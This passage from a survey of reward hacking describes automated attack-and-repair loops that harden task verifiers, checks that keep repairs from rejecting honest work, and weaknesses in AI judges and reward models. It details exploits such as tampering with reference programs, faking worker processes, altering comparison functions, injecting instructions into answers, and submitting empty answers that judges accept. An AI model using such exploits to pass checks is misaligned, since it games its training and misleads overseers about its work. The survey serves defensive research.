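```

A repair that fails validation never replaces the current version. If the fixer runs out of attempts, the loop can carry the unsolved exploit into the next round, where the fixer tries again without waiting for a new attack.

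In the sales example, the attacker might submit a program that prints the twelve expected totals. The judge confirms that the program never reads the sales records, and the fixer adds a second set of records with its own totals. The first draft of this repair compares the totals as text, so it rejects a correct program that prints 1200.0 where the test expects 1200.00. The fixer gets the draft back with that result and changes it to compare the totals as numbers. In the next round, the attacker reads the new test and stores both sets of totals in its program. The fixer then makes the grader generate new records for every run and calculate the totals itself.

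### What each role can see and change

The roles are separate agents, each working in a temporary container. The table shows their access in the version by Zeng and colleagues.

| Role | What it sees | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | The instruction, the verifier's source code, the output specification, and reports on its failed attempts in the same round | Its own workspace, from which only the listed files reach the grader |
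| Judge | The instruction, the reward, a summary of the attack, and the end of the verifier's output | Nothing |
| Fixer | The instruction, the attack, the task's files, the reference solution, some other honest solutions, and the reasons for any rejection | The tests, the files that build the environment, and the output specification |
| Patch reviewer | The instruction and the task's files before and after the repair | Nothing |
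| Solver, during validation | The instruction | Its own workspace |

The fixer cannot edit the instruction or the reference solution, because it could then block an exploit by changing the task. It receives honest solutions as examples of what its repair must still accept. Its prompt includes a warning that these are only a sample, since a repair that accepted only those solutions would also change the task.

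The solver used for validation works without hints, because it tests whether an ordinary agent can still do the task. If it fails, the loop may run a second solver that can read the verifier. The second solver's result cannot get the repair accepted, but it helps the fixer work out whether the repair made the task impossible or only harder to understand.

The judge is prompted to trust the verifier's output over the attacker's own account. *Gym-Anything* (Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck, 2026) addresses a similar problem in agents that set up software for training tasks. Those agents sometimes reported success while the program was still showing a setup screen, so a second agent checked the screenshots and logs.

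If the judge mistakes an exploit for honest work, the weakness stays open. The opposite error leads the fixer to try to block a legitimate solution, and only the validation step can stop it.

### Three versions of the loop

The design by Zeng and colleagues builds on the one Zhong and colleagues published in June 2026. BenchJack also has a repair loop, but it works on a whole benchmark at once.

| | BenchJack | Zhong and colleagues, June | Zeng and colleagues, October |
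|---|---|---|---|
| What a loop repairs | A whole benchmark | One task | One task |
| Roles | Attacker and fixer | Attacker, fixer and solver | Attacker, judge, fixer, patch reviewer and solver |
| What the attacker reads | The benchmark's source code | The verifier's source code, except in the last rounds | The verifier's source code and the output specification |
| Where grading happens | Wherever the benchmark does it | In the agent's container | In a separate sandbox |
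| Who rules out honest work | The attacker's own validation step | The fixer | The judge |
| How tasks share repairs | Through the benchmark's common code | Through a code repository | Through written notes, on KernelBench only |

Zhong and colleagues allowed one repair per round. If the solver failed, the loop discarded the repair and gave the fixer the failure record in the next round. Zeng and colleagues let the fixer revise a rejected repair several times within a round. They also added checks on honest work, because a single solver attempt tests only one way of doing the task.

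In BenchJack's loop, an ordinary coding agent receives a working exploit and a list of the flaws behind it, then patches the benchmark. BenchJack audits the patched benchmark from the beginning. The loop ends when BenchJack can no longer build an exploit, or when fixing the remaining flaws would require redesigning the benchmark.

Wang and colleagues ran this loop for three rounds on AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. The share of hackable tasks fell in every round and ended below 10% on all four benchmarks, reaching zero on WebArena and OSWorld. The share started near 100% on three of them. Wang and colleagues say the same of AgentBench, but BenchJack's original exploit had passed only 300 of its 903 tasks.

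These were the favourable cases, because Wang and colleagues chose the four benchmarks on which a single round of patching had worked best. They attribute the weaker results on the other six, which include SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, to designs in which the agent and the verifier share too much for a code patch to separate them. This explanation is plausible but doesn't fit perfectly, because their audit also listed poor isolation among the main flaws of SWE-bench Pro, one of the four.

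The results for the four benchmarks give only the share of tasks that BenchJack could still hack, so they don't show whether honest solutions still pass. They also come from the same attacker that guided the repairs, and another attacker might find exploits that BenchJack missed.

Related methods in software testing and security share parts of this loop. As Zeng and colleagues describe it, Meta's Automated Compliance Hardener uses a language model to plant faults that a program's existing tests fail to detect. It then writes tests that catch the faults and still pass on the original program. This strengthens tests against plausible programming mistakes, but it would not reveal that a submission can interfere with the timer. Another system, RvB, alternates attacks and repairs on vulnerable software and on the filters that stop chatbots from answering harmful requests. It also checks that harmless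 requests still get through, a job much like the solver's.

### Why the attacker may read the verifier

An agent in training or evaluation normally sees the instruction and its workspace, but not the verifier. Zhong and colleagues let the loop's attacker read the verifier anyway, because a repair closes a weakness no matter how the attacker found it. Reading the source code can help a weaker model find exploits that a stronger model might discover without it.

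The KernelBench attack that slowed down the reference program is an example. In principle, an attacker could find it knowing only that the score is a ratio of two running times. But none of 49 blind attempts on that task found it, while the loop's verifier-aware attackers found it twice.

Zeng and colleagues ran the loop on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, with and without letting the attacker read the verifier. They then attacked the repaired tasks with Claude Opus 5, a stronger model than the one in the loop. Opus 5's verifier-aware attacks succeeded in 63.1% of trials when the loop's attacker had been able to read the verifier, compared with 91.2% when it had not.

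Giving the loop's attacker access to the verifier also led to better protection against blind attackers, who succeeded in 12.1% of trials, compared with 25.8% after the loop with a blind attacker. Separation alone had already reduced their success rate to 30.1%, so the loop with a blind attacker added little. That loop cost only about a third as much to run, probably because its attacker ran out of exploits sooner. In the KernelBench experiments by Zhong and colleagues, the loops with blind attackers stopped within five rounds, while the attacker in the main run, which had verifier access, was still finding exploits after 14.

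A loop with a blind attacker can even make a verifier easier to hack. Zhong and colleagues ran one on 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, sharing repairs between tasks, and the success rate of hinted attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 42.9% to 50.7%. They think the loop's attacker never tried the program replacements that the hints describe, so the fixers didn't block those replacements and added more scripts that the replacements could exploit. When the loop's attacker had access to the verifier, the rate fell to 35.1%.

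The two studies differ on whether an exploit matters if nobody could find it without the source code. Zhong and colleagues told the attacker to ignore such exploits, for example overwriting a particular internal variable by name. They also withdrew source code access for the last rounds to check that the repaired verifier held up under realistic conditions. Zeng and colleagues kept access throughout and told the attacker to assume that its opponent already knew the defence. Their approach is more cautious and better suited to training, where a model may learn details of the verifier from many rewarded attempts. However, it could also lead to repairs for attacks that would never happen.

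### Five repairs to one task

Zeng and colleagues give a full history of the KernelBench task of finding a faster way to average a large array. The loop found five false assumptions, one after another, even with separate grading and an outside profiler.

| Round | Assumption that broke | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The saved reference answers reach the grader unchanged | Copy only the solution file to the grader |
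| 2 | The submission cannot read the saved answers while it runs | Run the submission before the reference program creates them |
| 3 | The reference program's code stays the same while the submission runs | Run the submission in its own directory with few privileges, and protect the reference code |
| 4 | A submission that is correct when checked is also correct when timed | Check the answer from every timed run |
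| 5 | Every timed run requires a new calculation | Use a new input for each run, and give both programs the same sequence |

All five repairs passed validation. The next three attacks failed and the loop stopped, although the CPU exploit that Opus 5 later used was still unpatched.

The second repair was too narrow. It kept the answers away from the submission by changing the order of events, but the submission could still write to the reference program's code. The third repair removed that permission. A fixer that had checked what else the submission could access might have made both changes at once.

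The fifth weakness existed from the start, but an attacker had little reason to use it before the fourth repair. While the grader ignored answers from timed runs, returning zeros was easier than calculating and storing a correct answer. Even a large collection of attacks on the original verifier might therefore have lacked the one that worked after the fourth repair.

Attacks on terminal tasks also changed as repairs were added. One SETA task asked for a program that shuts down a group of worker processes, first by request and then by force if a worker doesn't respond. The verifier originally relied on log entries, so the first repair made it monitor the processes directly. This required running the submitted program alongside the workers, which let it tamper with them.

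Two further repairs checked that the workers were genuine and behaved as expected, but the attacker replaced the workers with imitations that passed these checks. The fourth repair ran the submitted program with few privileges and protected the workers' files. Opus 5 succeeded in all three of its verifier-aware attacks before the loop and failed in all three afterwards.

In this task, a better test of behaviour created a new vulnerability because the grader had to run untrusted code. Zeng and colleagues found the same pattern in several of the 11 SETA histories they examined. A fixer that replaces a check on a file with a check on a running program should therefore restrict what the program can do at the same time.

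### Repairing after each attack or all at once

A cheaper method is to collect many attacks on the original verifier and repair it once. Zeng and colleagues compared this with the loop on the same 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. For each task, they ran up to 45 attempts to collect up to 15 successful attacks, then gave the successful attacks to the fixer for a single repair. They tested that repair with and without the validation step. The table shows the results for Opus 5 as a share of trials.

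| Version of the tasks | Blind attacks succeed | Hinted attacks succeed | Verifier-aware attacks succeed | Honest runs pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation only | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| One repair, with validation | 24.5% | 15.4% | 83.3% | 93.8% |
| One repair, without validation | 18.6% | 8.8% | 72.5% | 83.0% |
| Loop after 2 rounds | 18.3% | 10.5% | 76.8% | 92.8% |
| Loop after 15 rounds | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

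The fairest comparison is between the finished loop and the single repair with validation, since both had to keep honest solutions working. Verifier-aware attacks succeeded in 63.1% of trials after the loop and 83.3% after the validated single repair. Without validation, the single repair blocked more attacks but also failed many more honest runs.

The loop also used more computing, at an estimated cost of $153 for the 105 initial tasks, compared with $25 for the single repair. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that this difference makes it hard to say how much of the improvement comes from attacking again after each repair.

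The result after two rounds suggests that extra attacks don't fully explain the loop's advantage over the single repair. By then the loop had made at most six attack attempts per task, compared with the 45 allowed for the single repair, and it already did better against all three kinds of attack. But it could also have repaired the verifier twice by then, and the second repair may have helped regardless of when its attack was found. A better test would give the fixer the stored attacks in batches, with as many chances to repair the verifier as in the loop.

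A single repair can fall short, as it did in the Astropy task. Both methods gave the grader its own tests, but the tests used comparison functions from NumPy, a numerical library, and the submitted code could alter those functions while it ran. The loop's attacker discovered this when it attacked the new tests. The fixer then wrote a separate comparison function. When the attacker altered that function too, the fixer moved the comparison into the tests themselves. Later repairs checked the answers independently and made sure every test ran to the end.

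The verifier that was repaired only once was not attacked again during the repair process, so its tests still used the vulnerable NumPy functions. Opus 5's verifier-aware attacks succeeded in all three attempts against this verifier and in none of three against the one produced by the loop.

### Sharing repairs between tasks

All KernelBench tasks use the same timing and checking code, so a hundred separate loops could waste a lot of effort repeating the same repair. Zhong and colleagues gave the fixers a shared code repository. A fixer could add a repair that applied to every task, but had to leave out anything specific to its own task.

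When the repository had new repairs, the other tasks skipped their next attack, and their fixers worked the repairs into their verifiers. All tasks finished a round before any began the next, so they all worked from the same shared code. No task could skip its attack twice in a row. Otherwise, a task could have kept copying repairs and never tested its own verifier for weaknesses.

Over 14 rounds on 100 tasks, fixers working on 45 of the tasks made 171 additions to the repository. Zhong and colleagues traced the final verifier for one task, which was to find a faster way to multiply square matrices. Its surviving defences came from 15 of those additions, all made by fixers working on 13 other tasks. One defence ran the reference program and the submission in separate processes, another made the random test inputs unpredictable, and a third made the timer wait for all work on the graphics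 processor to finish.

To measure the benefit, Zhong and colleagues tested that verifier with 133 hinted attacks from Gemini 3.1 Pro:

| How the loop ran | Hinted attacks that succeed |
|---|---|
| No hardening | 62% |
| Blind attacker, no sharing | 52% |
| Blind attacker, shared repository | 6% |
| Verifier-aware attacker, no sharing | 2% |
| Verifier-aware attacker, shared repository | 0% |

Sharing made up for most of what the blind attacker missed, probably because attackers on many tasks were in effect searching the same verifier. Sharing added little when the attacker could read the verifier.

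Terminal-Bench tasks have less code in common, so sharing should help less there. With a verifier-aware attacker, adding the repository lowered the success rate of blind attacks from 24.0% to 16.9%, but the share of honest attempts that passed also fell, from 72.6% to 64.8%. With only 77 tasks, chance could explain part of either difference.

A shared repository can also spread bad repairs. On KernelBench, one widely shared defence disabled a part of Python that the standard method of loading custom kernels needs. To save time, Zhong and colleagues had validated defences with the reference solution instead of a solver. The reference solution never loads a custom kernel, so the defence passed even though it blocked most honest submissions.

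In round 11, the fixer for the matrix task tested the shared code with its own custom kernel, noticed the failure and narrowed the defence. The verifier's acceptance rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest kernels rose from zero to 94%. Over the next two rounds, the matrix task re-imported the broad version from tasks whose fixers had not run that test, which overwrote the correction and returned the acceptance rate to zero. The later automated edit that relaxed two defences had to remove the broad defence again.

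The repository did not record that the broad defence had broken honest work, so the fixers had no reason to prefer the corrected version. For their own KernelBench runs, Zeng and colleagues had the fixers share written notes. After each repair, the fixer writes down which attack it blocks, which honest behaviour it might prevent and what it assumes about the environment. The software running the loop then adds the code changes and whether the repair passed validation. It also keeps notes on rejected repairs so other fixers can avoid the same mistakes.

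A note changes another task's verifier only when a fixer applies it. The fixer can copy changes to the common code, but it must write the task-specific parts, such as how much numerical error to allow. The changed verifier then goes through validation for that task, including an attempt by a real solver. Validation should catch a defence that blocks a standard way of loading kernels, provided the solver or one of the stored solutions uses that method.

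The attacker also reads the notes, so it can start with attacks that worked on other tasks. Its prompt includes a warning that a defence described in a note may be missing from the verifier it is attacking. Zeng and colleagues did not compare KernelBench runs with and without the notes, so how much the notes helped is unknown.

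## Checking that a repair still accepts honest work

A verifier that rejects every submission has an attack success rate of zero. A fixer can produce such a verifier by accident, so a low attack success rate is little evidence of a good repair unless honest attempts still pass. The solver in the attack-and-repair loop is meant to catch bad repairs, but it can only catch those that block the kind of honest work it tries.

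### A repair that blocked everyone

Zhong and colleagues accepted repairs on KernelBench as long as the reference solution still passed. The task instructions showed PyTorch's standard method for loading a custom kernel as the normal way to submit one, but the reference solution never used it. The check therefore did not catch a repair that disabled this method.

After the run, the researchers showed the fixer's model some honest submissions that had failed and asked it to relax the defences that had rejected them. They then applied the same correction to earlier versions of the verifier. The table shows how each version scored the same kernels from Gemini 3.1 Pro. The unhardened verifier passed 62% of hinted attacks, 76% of blind attacks and 98% of honest kernels.

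| Round | Correction | Hinted attacks succeed | Blind attacks succeed | Honest kernels pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Before | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | After | 41% | 61% | 98% |
| 8 | Before | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | After | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| 11 | Before | 0% | 0% | 94% |
| 11 | After | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| 13 | Before | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 13 | After | 0% | 0% | 98% |

Claude Opus 4.7's honest kernels followed a similar pattern. Before the correction, none passed at rounds 5, 8 or 13. Afterwards, 92% passed at all four rounds, compared with 90% under the original verifier.

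At round 5, correcting the verifier to accept honest work again raised the success rate of Gemini's blind attacks from 0% to 61%. Most of these attacks had failed only because the verifier rejected almost everything. Anyone watching only the attack success rate would have thought the loop had already stopped blind attacks, when it still needed several more repairs. From round 8 onwards, the correction made the verifier accept honest work again without letting any of the test attacks back in.

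### Repairs that narrow a task

A repair can also reject some honest solutions while accepting others, which Zhong and colleagues call solution narrowing. Although their Terminal-Bench run checked each repair with one attempt by a real solver, the share of Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest attempts that passed fell from 76.1% to 65.2%. The share of tasks it solved at least once fell from 84.4% to 74.0%, though with 77 tasks chance could explain this second drop.

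Testing a repair on one honest solution is a weak check that it still accepts honest work. If the repair wrongly rejects 10% of honest solutions, testing one typical solution has a 10% chance of revealing the problem, and testing 12 independent ones has a 72% chance. Twelve real solutions usually provide less protection than that, because solutions to the same task often resemble one another. Small losses also add up across repairs, so ten repairs that each reject 3% of the remaining honest solutions would together reject 26% of the original set.

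The honest pass rate can fall even if the repaired verifier rejects no correct work. Both this study and the later one by Zeng and colleagues count an honest attempt as passing if it earns the reward, without checking whether the work is correct. Some attempts that passed the original tests may have contained mistakes that the stronger tests now catch. Somebody has to examine the rejected work to tell false rejections from correct ones.

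### Three checks before a repair is accepted

Zeng and colleagues put every proposed repair through three checks, which they call gates.

The first is a patch review, in which a model compares the task's files before and after the repair. It rejects changes that hide the tests, alter what counts as completing the task, or remove or weaken an important check without replacing it. This catches a fixer that makes honest solutions pass by making the tests easier.

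Next, the loop replays a collection of known honest solutions against the repaired verifier, and every one must pass. The collection starts with the reference solution, if usable, and earlier successful runs by weaker models. Before adding a run, the researchers replay it and check that it is not a reward hack. Otherwise, the loop could reject a repair for blocking an exploit.

Finally, a solver attempts the task from the original instruction, without seeing the reference solution or the verifier. If the solver passes, the loop adds its solution to the collection where possible, so later repairs must accept that approach too. The loop skips the replay if the review rejects the repair, and skips the solver if any replay fails.

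Replaying stored solutions is not enough to show that a repair still accepts honest work. In the image-classifier task, a repair added checks on the images' contents to stop attackers from looking up answers by file name, but it also left a needed program file off the list of files sent to the grader. All 11 stored solutions passed, and the problem appeared only when the fresh solver wrote a launcher that used the missing file.

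The loop rejected the repair and reported the missing file to the fixer. The fixer added that file to the list and kept the new checks on the images. The 11 stored solutions passed again, and so did another fresh attempt.

### How much the checks help

Zeng and colleagues repeated their Terminal-Bench run with each check removed in turn, and once with all of them removed. The table shows Claude Opus 5's results on the final verifiers as a share of trials.

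| Checks used | Honest runs pass | Blind attacks succeed | Verifier-aware attacks succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |
| No replay | 87.6% | 9.5% | 65.7% |
| No fresh solver | 91.5% | 9.8% | 73.2% |
| No patch review | 93.5% | 13.7% | 66.3% |
| None | 71.2% | 7.5% | 57.5% |

Removing all three checks lowered the honest pass rate by 20 percentage points. Most of the drop came early, and the rate had already fallen to 74.8% after two rounds.

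The losses were concentrated in certain tasks. Without the checks, Opus 5 failed all three honest attempts on about 27 of the 102 tasks, compared with two when the loop used every check. On the remaining 75 or so, about 97% of its attempts passed. The unchecked repairs seem to have broken about a quarter of the tasks and left the rest almost unharmed. The broken tasks probably also explain some of the lower attack success rates in the bottom row, because a verifier that rejects everything also rejects attacks.

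The evidence on the individual checks is much weaker. Removing replay lowered honest passes by 3.6 points, but with three attempts on each of 102 tasks, a difference of that size could be due to chance. Removing either of the other checks didn't lower honest passes. The checks overlap, so when one is missing, the other two may catch most of the same faults.

Dropping the fresh solver unexpectedly raised the success rate of verifier-aware attacks by about 10 points, possibly because a failed solve gives the fixer detailed feedback and another chance to revise its repair. If so, the solver helps improve repairs as well as reject bad ones.

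Even with all three checks, hardening lowered the rate of honest passes on SETA, the collection of automatically generated tasks, from 92.5% to 84.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 95.3% to 90.3% for Opus 5. The weaker model used as the solver in the loop may not have tried some of the approaches these models use.

### Running the new tests

When the repair is a new test, developers can check it directly by running it on the reference solution and on the exploit. Rajan found that an AI judge is a poor substitute for this check.

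Rajan had a model write extra tests for 11 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that an audit had marked for repair. In the first run, an AI judge read each test and decided whether it would block the exploit. In the later runs, Rajan first ran each test on the reference fix and discarded those that failed. In the main run with this check, 105 tests gave a clear result, and 65 of them (61.9%) failed on the reference fix, so adding any of those 65 would have made the verifier reject a correct solution.

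Some of the faults were simple. One test could not run because it imported a module incorrectly. Another expected Django's `escape` function to turn HTML codes back into ordinary characters, the opposite of what it does. The judge had approved both tests. It identified what each was meant to check but did not detect the errors.

Rajan then ran the tests that the judge had approved in four versions of the repair process. Running them gave a clear answer for 61 of the 92 approvals, and the judge was wrong on 30 of those 61.

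| Result of running the approved test | No reference check | With reference check (three runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Passes on the reference and fails on the exploit | 5 | 26 |
| Fails on the reference | 14 | 0 |
| Passes on both, so blocks nothing | 0 | 16 |
| No clear result | 5 | 26 |

Running the tests on the reference solution eliminated every case of a test rejecting that solution, but it could not detect tests that also accept the exploit. Detecting those requires running the tests on the exploit too.

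The difference overturned the paper's original result. The June 2026 version reported that the loop upgraded 9 of the 11 tasks with the reference check and 10 without it. Those totals relied on the judge's opinion that the new tests blocked the exploits. A later version found that only 8 of the 11 tasks were hackable. In the run without the reference check, the judge called 7 of those 8 repaired, but execution confirmed only one of those repairs.

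In the other three tasks, an error in the audit made the repair impossible, because the supposed exploits behaved like the reference fix. No reliable test can accept the reference and reject a patch that does the same thing, so the fixer could only write a test that blocked nothing or one that rejected correct work. Two of the faulty tests that Rajan examined closely targeted copies of the reference fix.

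With the reference check, execution confirmed two of the five repaired tasks that the judge had approved. This run is not a fair test of the method, because a software error gave the fixer the wrong targets. The program looked up exploits by their position in a results file that a later experiment had overwritten, so 19 of the 20 exploits it used differed from the ones Rajan had confirmed.

A second error affected the script that Rajan used to recheck the tests. When part of an exploit patch did not fit the code, the script dropped that part and ran the tests anyway. Neither error produced a warning.

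### A rule for accepting repair tests

Under Rajan's recommendations, a repair test must pass on the reference solution and fail on the exploit, and both results must come from running the test. A crashed or skipped test counts as a failed check. If either patch does not apply in full, the process should stop with an error, because otherwise the test might seem to reject an exploit that was never properly installed.

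The second set of records in the sales example satisfies the rule, because the reference program adds them up correctly and the program with memorised totals does not.

Rajan later applied the rule to a much larger set of 324 wrong fixes in the training data for SWE-agent-LM-32B. For 290 of them, a model wrote a test that passed on the reference and failed on the wrong fix. It found no such test for the other 34, which remain unrepaired.

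The rule doesn't cover how a new test treats other people's work. Rajan wrote tests for eight DeepSWE tasks to block 12 patches already confirmed as wrong. When he ran them on all 437 passing patches for those tasks on the public leaderboard, they rejected the 12 and another 19. Nobody has reviewed the 19, so they could be wrong too, or they could be honest solutions that the new tests are too narrow to accept.

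### When the reference is wrong or too narrow

In the sales example, a test that requires the original adding-up function could satisfy the rule and still reject honest rewrites. The rule compares only two submissions, so it cannot show whether the test depends on a detail that honest solutions may change.

The reference solution may also do more than the instruction asks. In two tasks from Nvidia's Open-SWE-Traces, the original developers had fixed the reported bug and made unrelated changes, and the tests checked only the unrelated changes. An agent that fixed only the bug could therefore fail, and one that ignored the bug could earn the reward. Adding tests based on the same solution could repeat the problem unless somebody compares the tests with the instruction, as TestJack does.

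Discarding every test that the reference fails can hide errors in the reference, because a test that correctly checks for the right behaviour will fail on a faulty reference and be discarded. A failed reference check is therefore a reason to examine both the test and the reference.

Some repairs need an expert to decide how large an error is acceptable. One task in Terminal-Bench-Science asks for a map of magnetic susceptibility, and its verifier accepts a map whose values are all 1.34 times those of the reference. Rajan did not fix this weakness because the method the task calls for can legitimately underestimate the values.

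### False rejections in published benchmarks

Existing benchmarks also reject correct work, even when no automated fixer has changed them. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks, 27.6% of the benchmark. At least 59.4% of those tasks had tests that reject correct solutions, according to *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), a page by the research organisation Epoch AI.

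That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full benchmark. The rate for the remaining tasks could be very different, because OpenAI chose tasks that models often failed, and tests that reject correct solutions would be more common among those.

Benchmark developers normally confirm that the reference solution passes, but these faults are hard to find that way. A test that requires one of the reference's arbitrary choices will pass this check every time. To find the fault, someone has to try a different correct solution or compare the test with the instruction.

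In July, OpenAI published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which examined SWE-bench Pro. SWE-bench Pro V2 followed after what Rajan describes as a 404-hour repair. Rajan attacked 100 of the V2 tasks and found that 23 still accepted a wrong patch. In another 35, a patch passed but Rajan's checks could not determine whether it was correct. A benchmark can therefore still accept wrong patches after the tests that unfairly reject correct ones have been fixed.

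### Repairing what was not broken

An automated fixer may also change something that worked. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in websites that language models generate as practice environments for web agents. These sites often have broken links, missing buttons or prices that differ between pages, so some tasks are impossible.

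The researchers labelled 1,286 faults in 80 websites by hand and compared five ways of finding and repairing them. They called an edit a false repair if it responded to a reported fault that their manual check had not confirmed. This differs from false rejection, since an unnecessary edit may do no harm. The last column comes from a separate test of how often people could complete the sites' tasks after the repairs.

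| Method of finding faults | Real faults found | False repairs | Tasks people completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 39.4% | 1.2% | 27.2% |
| One language model | 66.7% | 8.9% | 54.3% |
| Majority vote of five model outputs | 73.6% | 6.1% | 69.1% |
| AutoGen, a general multi-agent framework | 79.5% | 4.8% | 89.2% |
| The researchers' own system | 87.2% | 2.7% | 91.4% |

Fixed rules produced the fewest false repairs, but people completed fewer tasks on the sites repaired this way than on the unrepaired sites, where they completed 36.9%. The rules missed most of the faults, and about 28% of the repairs to real faults either failed or created another serious fault. A low false-repair rate is therefore not enough to show that a repair process is safe, so someone also has to attempt the tasks after the repairs.

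A test of whether repaired tasks can still be completed should not rely only on the checker that guided the repairs. In one team's system, that checker marked 94.8% of tasks as possible, while a separately written checker marked 92.9%. When the team replayed a sample of tasks by hand, they could complete 91.7% of them.

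## Hardening AI judges and learned reward models

A developer can usually fix a test suite that accepts wrong work by changing the faulty line of code. An AI judge or learned reward model has no such line, because its verdicts depend on billions of numbers set during training. Developers can retrain it on examples of its mistakes, change its prompt or rubric, or add a second check. Retraining and rewording can also change verdicts on answers nobody has examined, so a repair that blocks one exploit may open another.

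### Hidden instructions and empty answers

A submission can contain text that tells the AI judge what to decide, as with WebArena's judge. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes an attack that uses optimisation to find wording that sways the judge, so a filter for known phrases is a weak defence.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, added instructions of this kind to wrong answers for 471 maths problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B accepted 35.2% of these answers, while Qwen2.5-7B, a general model of the same size, accepted 0.2%, so a model that is better at a subject is not necessarily a safer judge of it.

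Some AI judges accept responses that contain no answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025) discovered this when an RLVR run collapsed. The model in training had stopped solving problems and was submitting phrases that only introduce an answer, such as "Solution". The judge kept accepting them even though it had the correct answer for comparison.

The researchers then submitted ten empty responses, some of them a single punctuation mark, to a range of judges on five sets of questions. The table shows how often each judge accepted them.

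| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on graded answers | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, with empty answers added (Master-RM-7B) | 0.1% | 2.9% |

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer judges may do better.

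The last row shows results for the repaired judge. Zhao and colleagues started with an existing set of 160,000 graded answers. For 20,000 of the questions, they had a model write a solution, kept only its first sentence, and labelled that sentence as a wrong answer. They made sure that none of these sentences matched any of the ten test responses, so the judge had to generalise to reject the test responses.

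Most of the improvement came before the repair, when fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary graded answers cut its average rate from 12.6% to 1.1%. Adding the empty answers removed most of the remainder. The repair did little harm to the grading of honest work. On 500 answers graded by people, the judge trained with the empty answers had an agreement score of 0.90, compared with 0.91 for the one trained without them, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

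Changing the prompt gave mixed results. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question and left only the response and the correct answer, Qwen2.5-72B's false acceptances on school maths problems fell from 87.6% to zero. The survey suggests this is because judges tend to solve the question themselves, and can then mistakenly compare their own answer with the reference instead of the submitted one. On general reasoning problems, the same change lowered the rate only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and judges often need the question to grade those responses.

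Asking Qwen2.5-7B to reason before judging and taking the majority of five verdicts raised its false acceptance rate on the school maths problems from 12.8% to 87.6%.

### Rubric items met in wording only

With a rubric, the judge decides whether the answer meets each item, and the reward is the weighted share of items met. Suppose the sales task also asked for a short note, and one rubric item required the note to explain the error and list the affected months. A judge might mark that item as met when the note explains the error but lists no months, or when it only mentions refunds.

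In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 steps, they counted the rubric items that the judge had just started to credit but that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected.

| Judge used in training | Newly credited items that were wrong, medical | Newly credited items that were wrong, science |
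|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The weak judge's errors also hurt performance on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended.

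Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited items into three types of about equal size. The judge accepted part of a requirement as the whole, credited something the answer did not state, or accepted a related topic in place of the specific claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the three types occurred in almost the same proportions for both. Splitting an item that asks for two things into two items would be a natural way to fix the first type.

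A better judge cannot make up for what a rubric leaves out. Even with the strong judge, training made answers more complete by the rubric's standards but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. According to Gupta and Joshi, judges who graded without the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts.

Two methods from 2026 change the rubric itself. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in a rubric and repairs them before training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random selection of rubric items at each training step, so the rubric varies from step to step. The paper also checks that the reward on the full rubric still rises, because a method could appear to reduce hacking just by slowing all learning.

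How soon a model starts to exploit a judge's weakness varies widely. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) presents a test bed in which researchers plant known biases in a judge and watch for when a model starts to exploit them. In an experiment of this kind that Gupta and Joshi review, models exploited six of eight planted biases after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two.

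### Adversarial training of a reward model

Developers train a reward model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, so that it scores the preferred answer higher. To repair the model, they find bad answers that it scores highly and add them to the training data as rejected examples.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, automated this search with a method called Adv-RM. The attacker needs a way to tell that a high-scoring answer is bad without asking a person each time, so Adv-RM uses a second reward model. If the two models disagree sharply, the answer is probably unlike anything in their training data, and it is often poor. The attacker's reward for giving answer *y* to prompt *x* is

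*R*<sub>adv</sub>(*x*, *y*) = *R*<sub>1</sub>(*x*, *y*) − *λR*<sub>2</sub>(*x*, *y*) if *R*<sub>1</sub>(*x*, *y*) > *T*(*x*),

*R*<sub>adv</sub>(*x*, *y*) = *R*<sub>1</sub>(*x*, *y*) − *C* otherwise.

*R*<sub>1</sub> is the score from the model under attack, and *R*<sub>2</sub> is the score from the second model. *T*(*x*) is the average score that the model under attack gives to ordinary answers to that prompt. *λ* sets how much a low second score counts, and *C* is a penalty large enough to make any answer below the threshold a bad choice.

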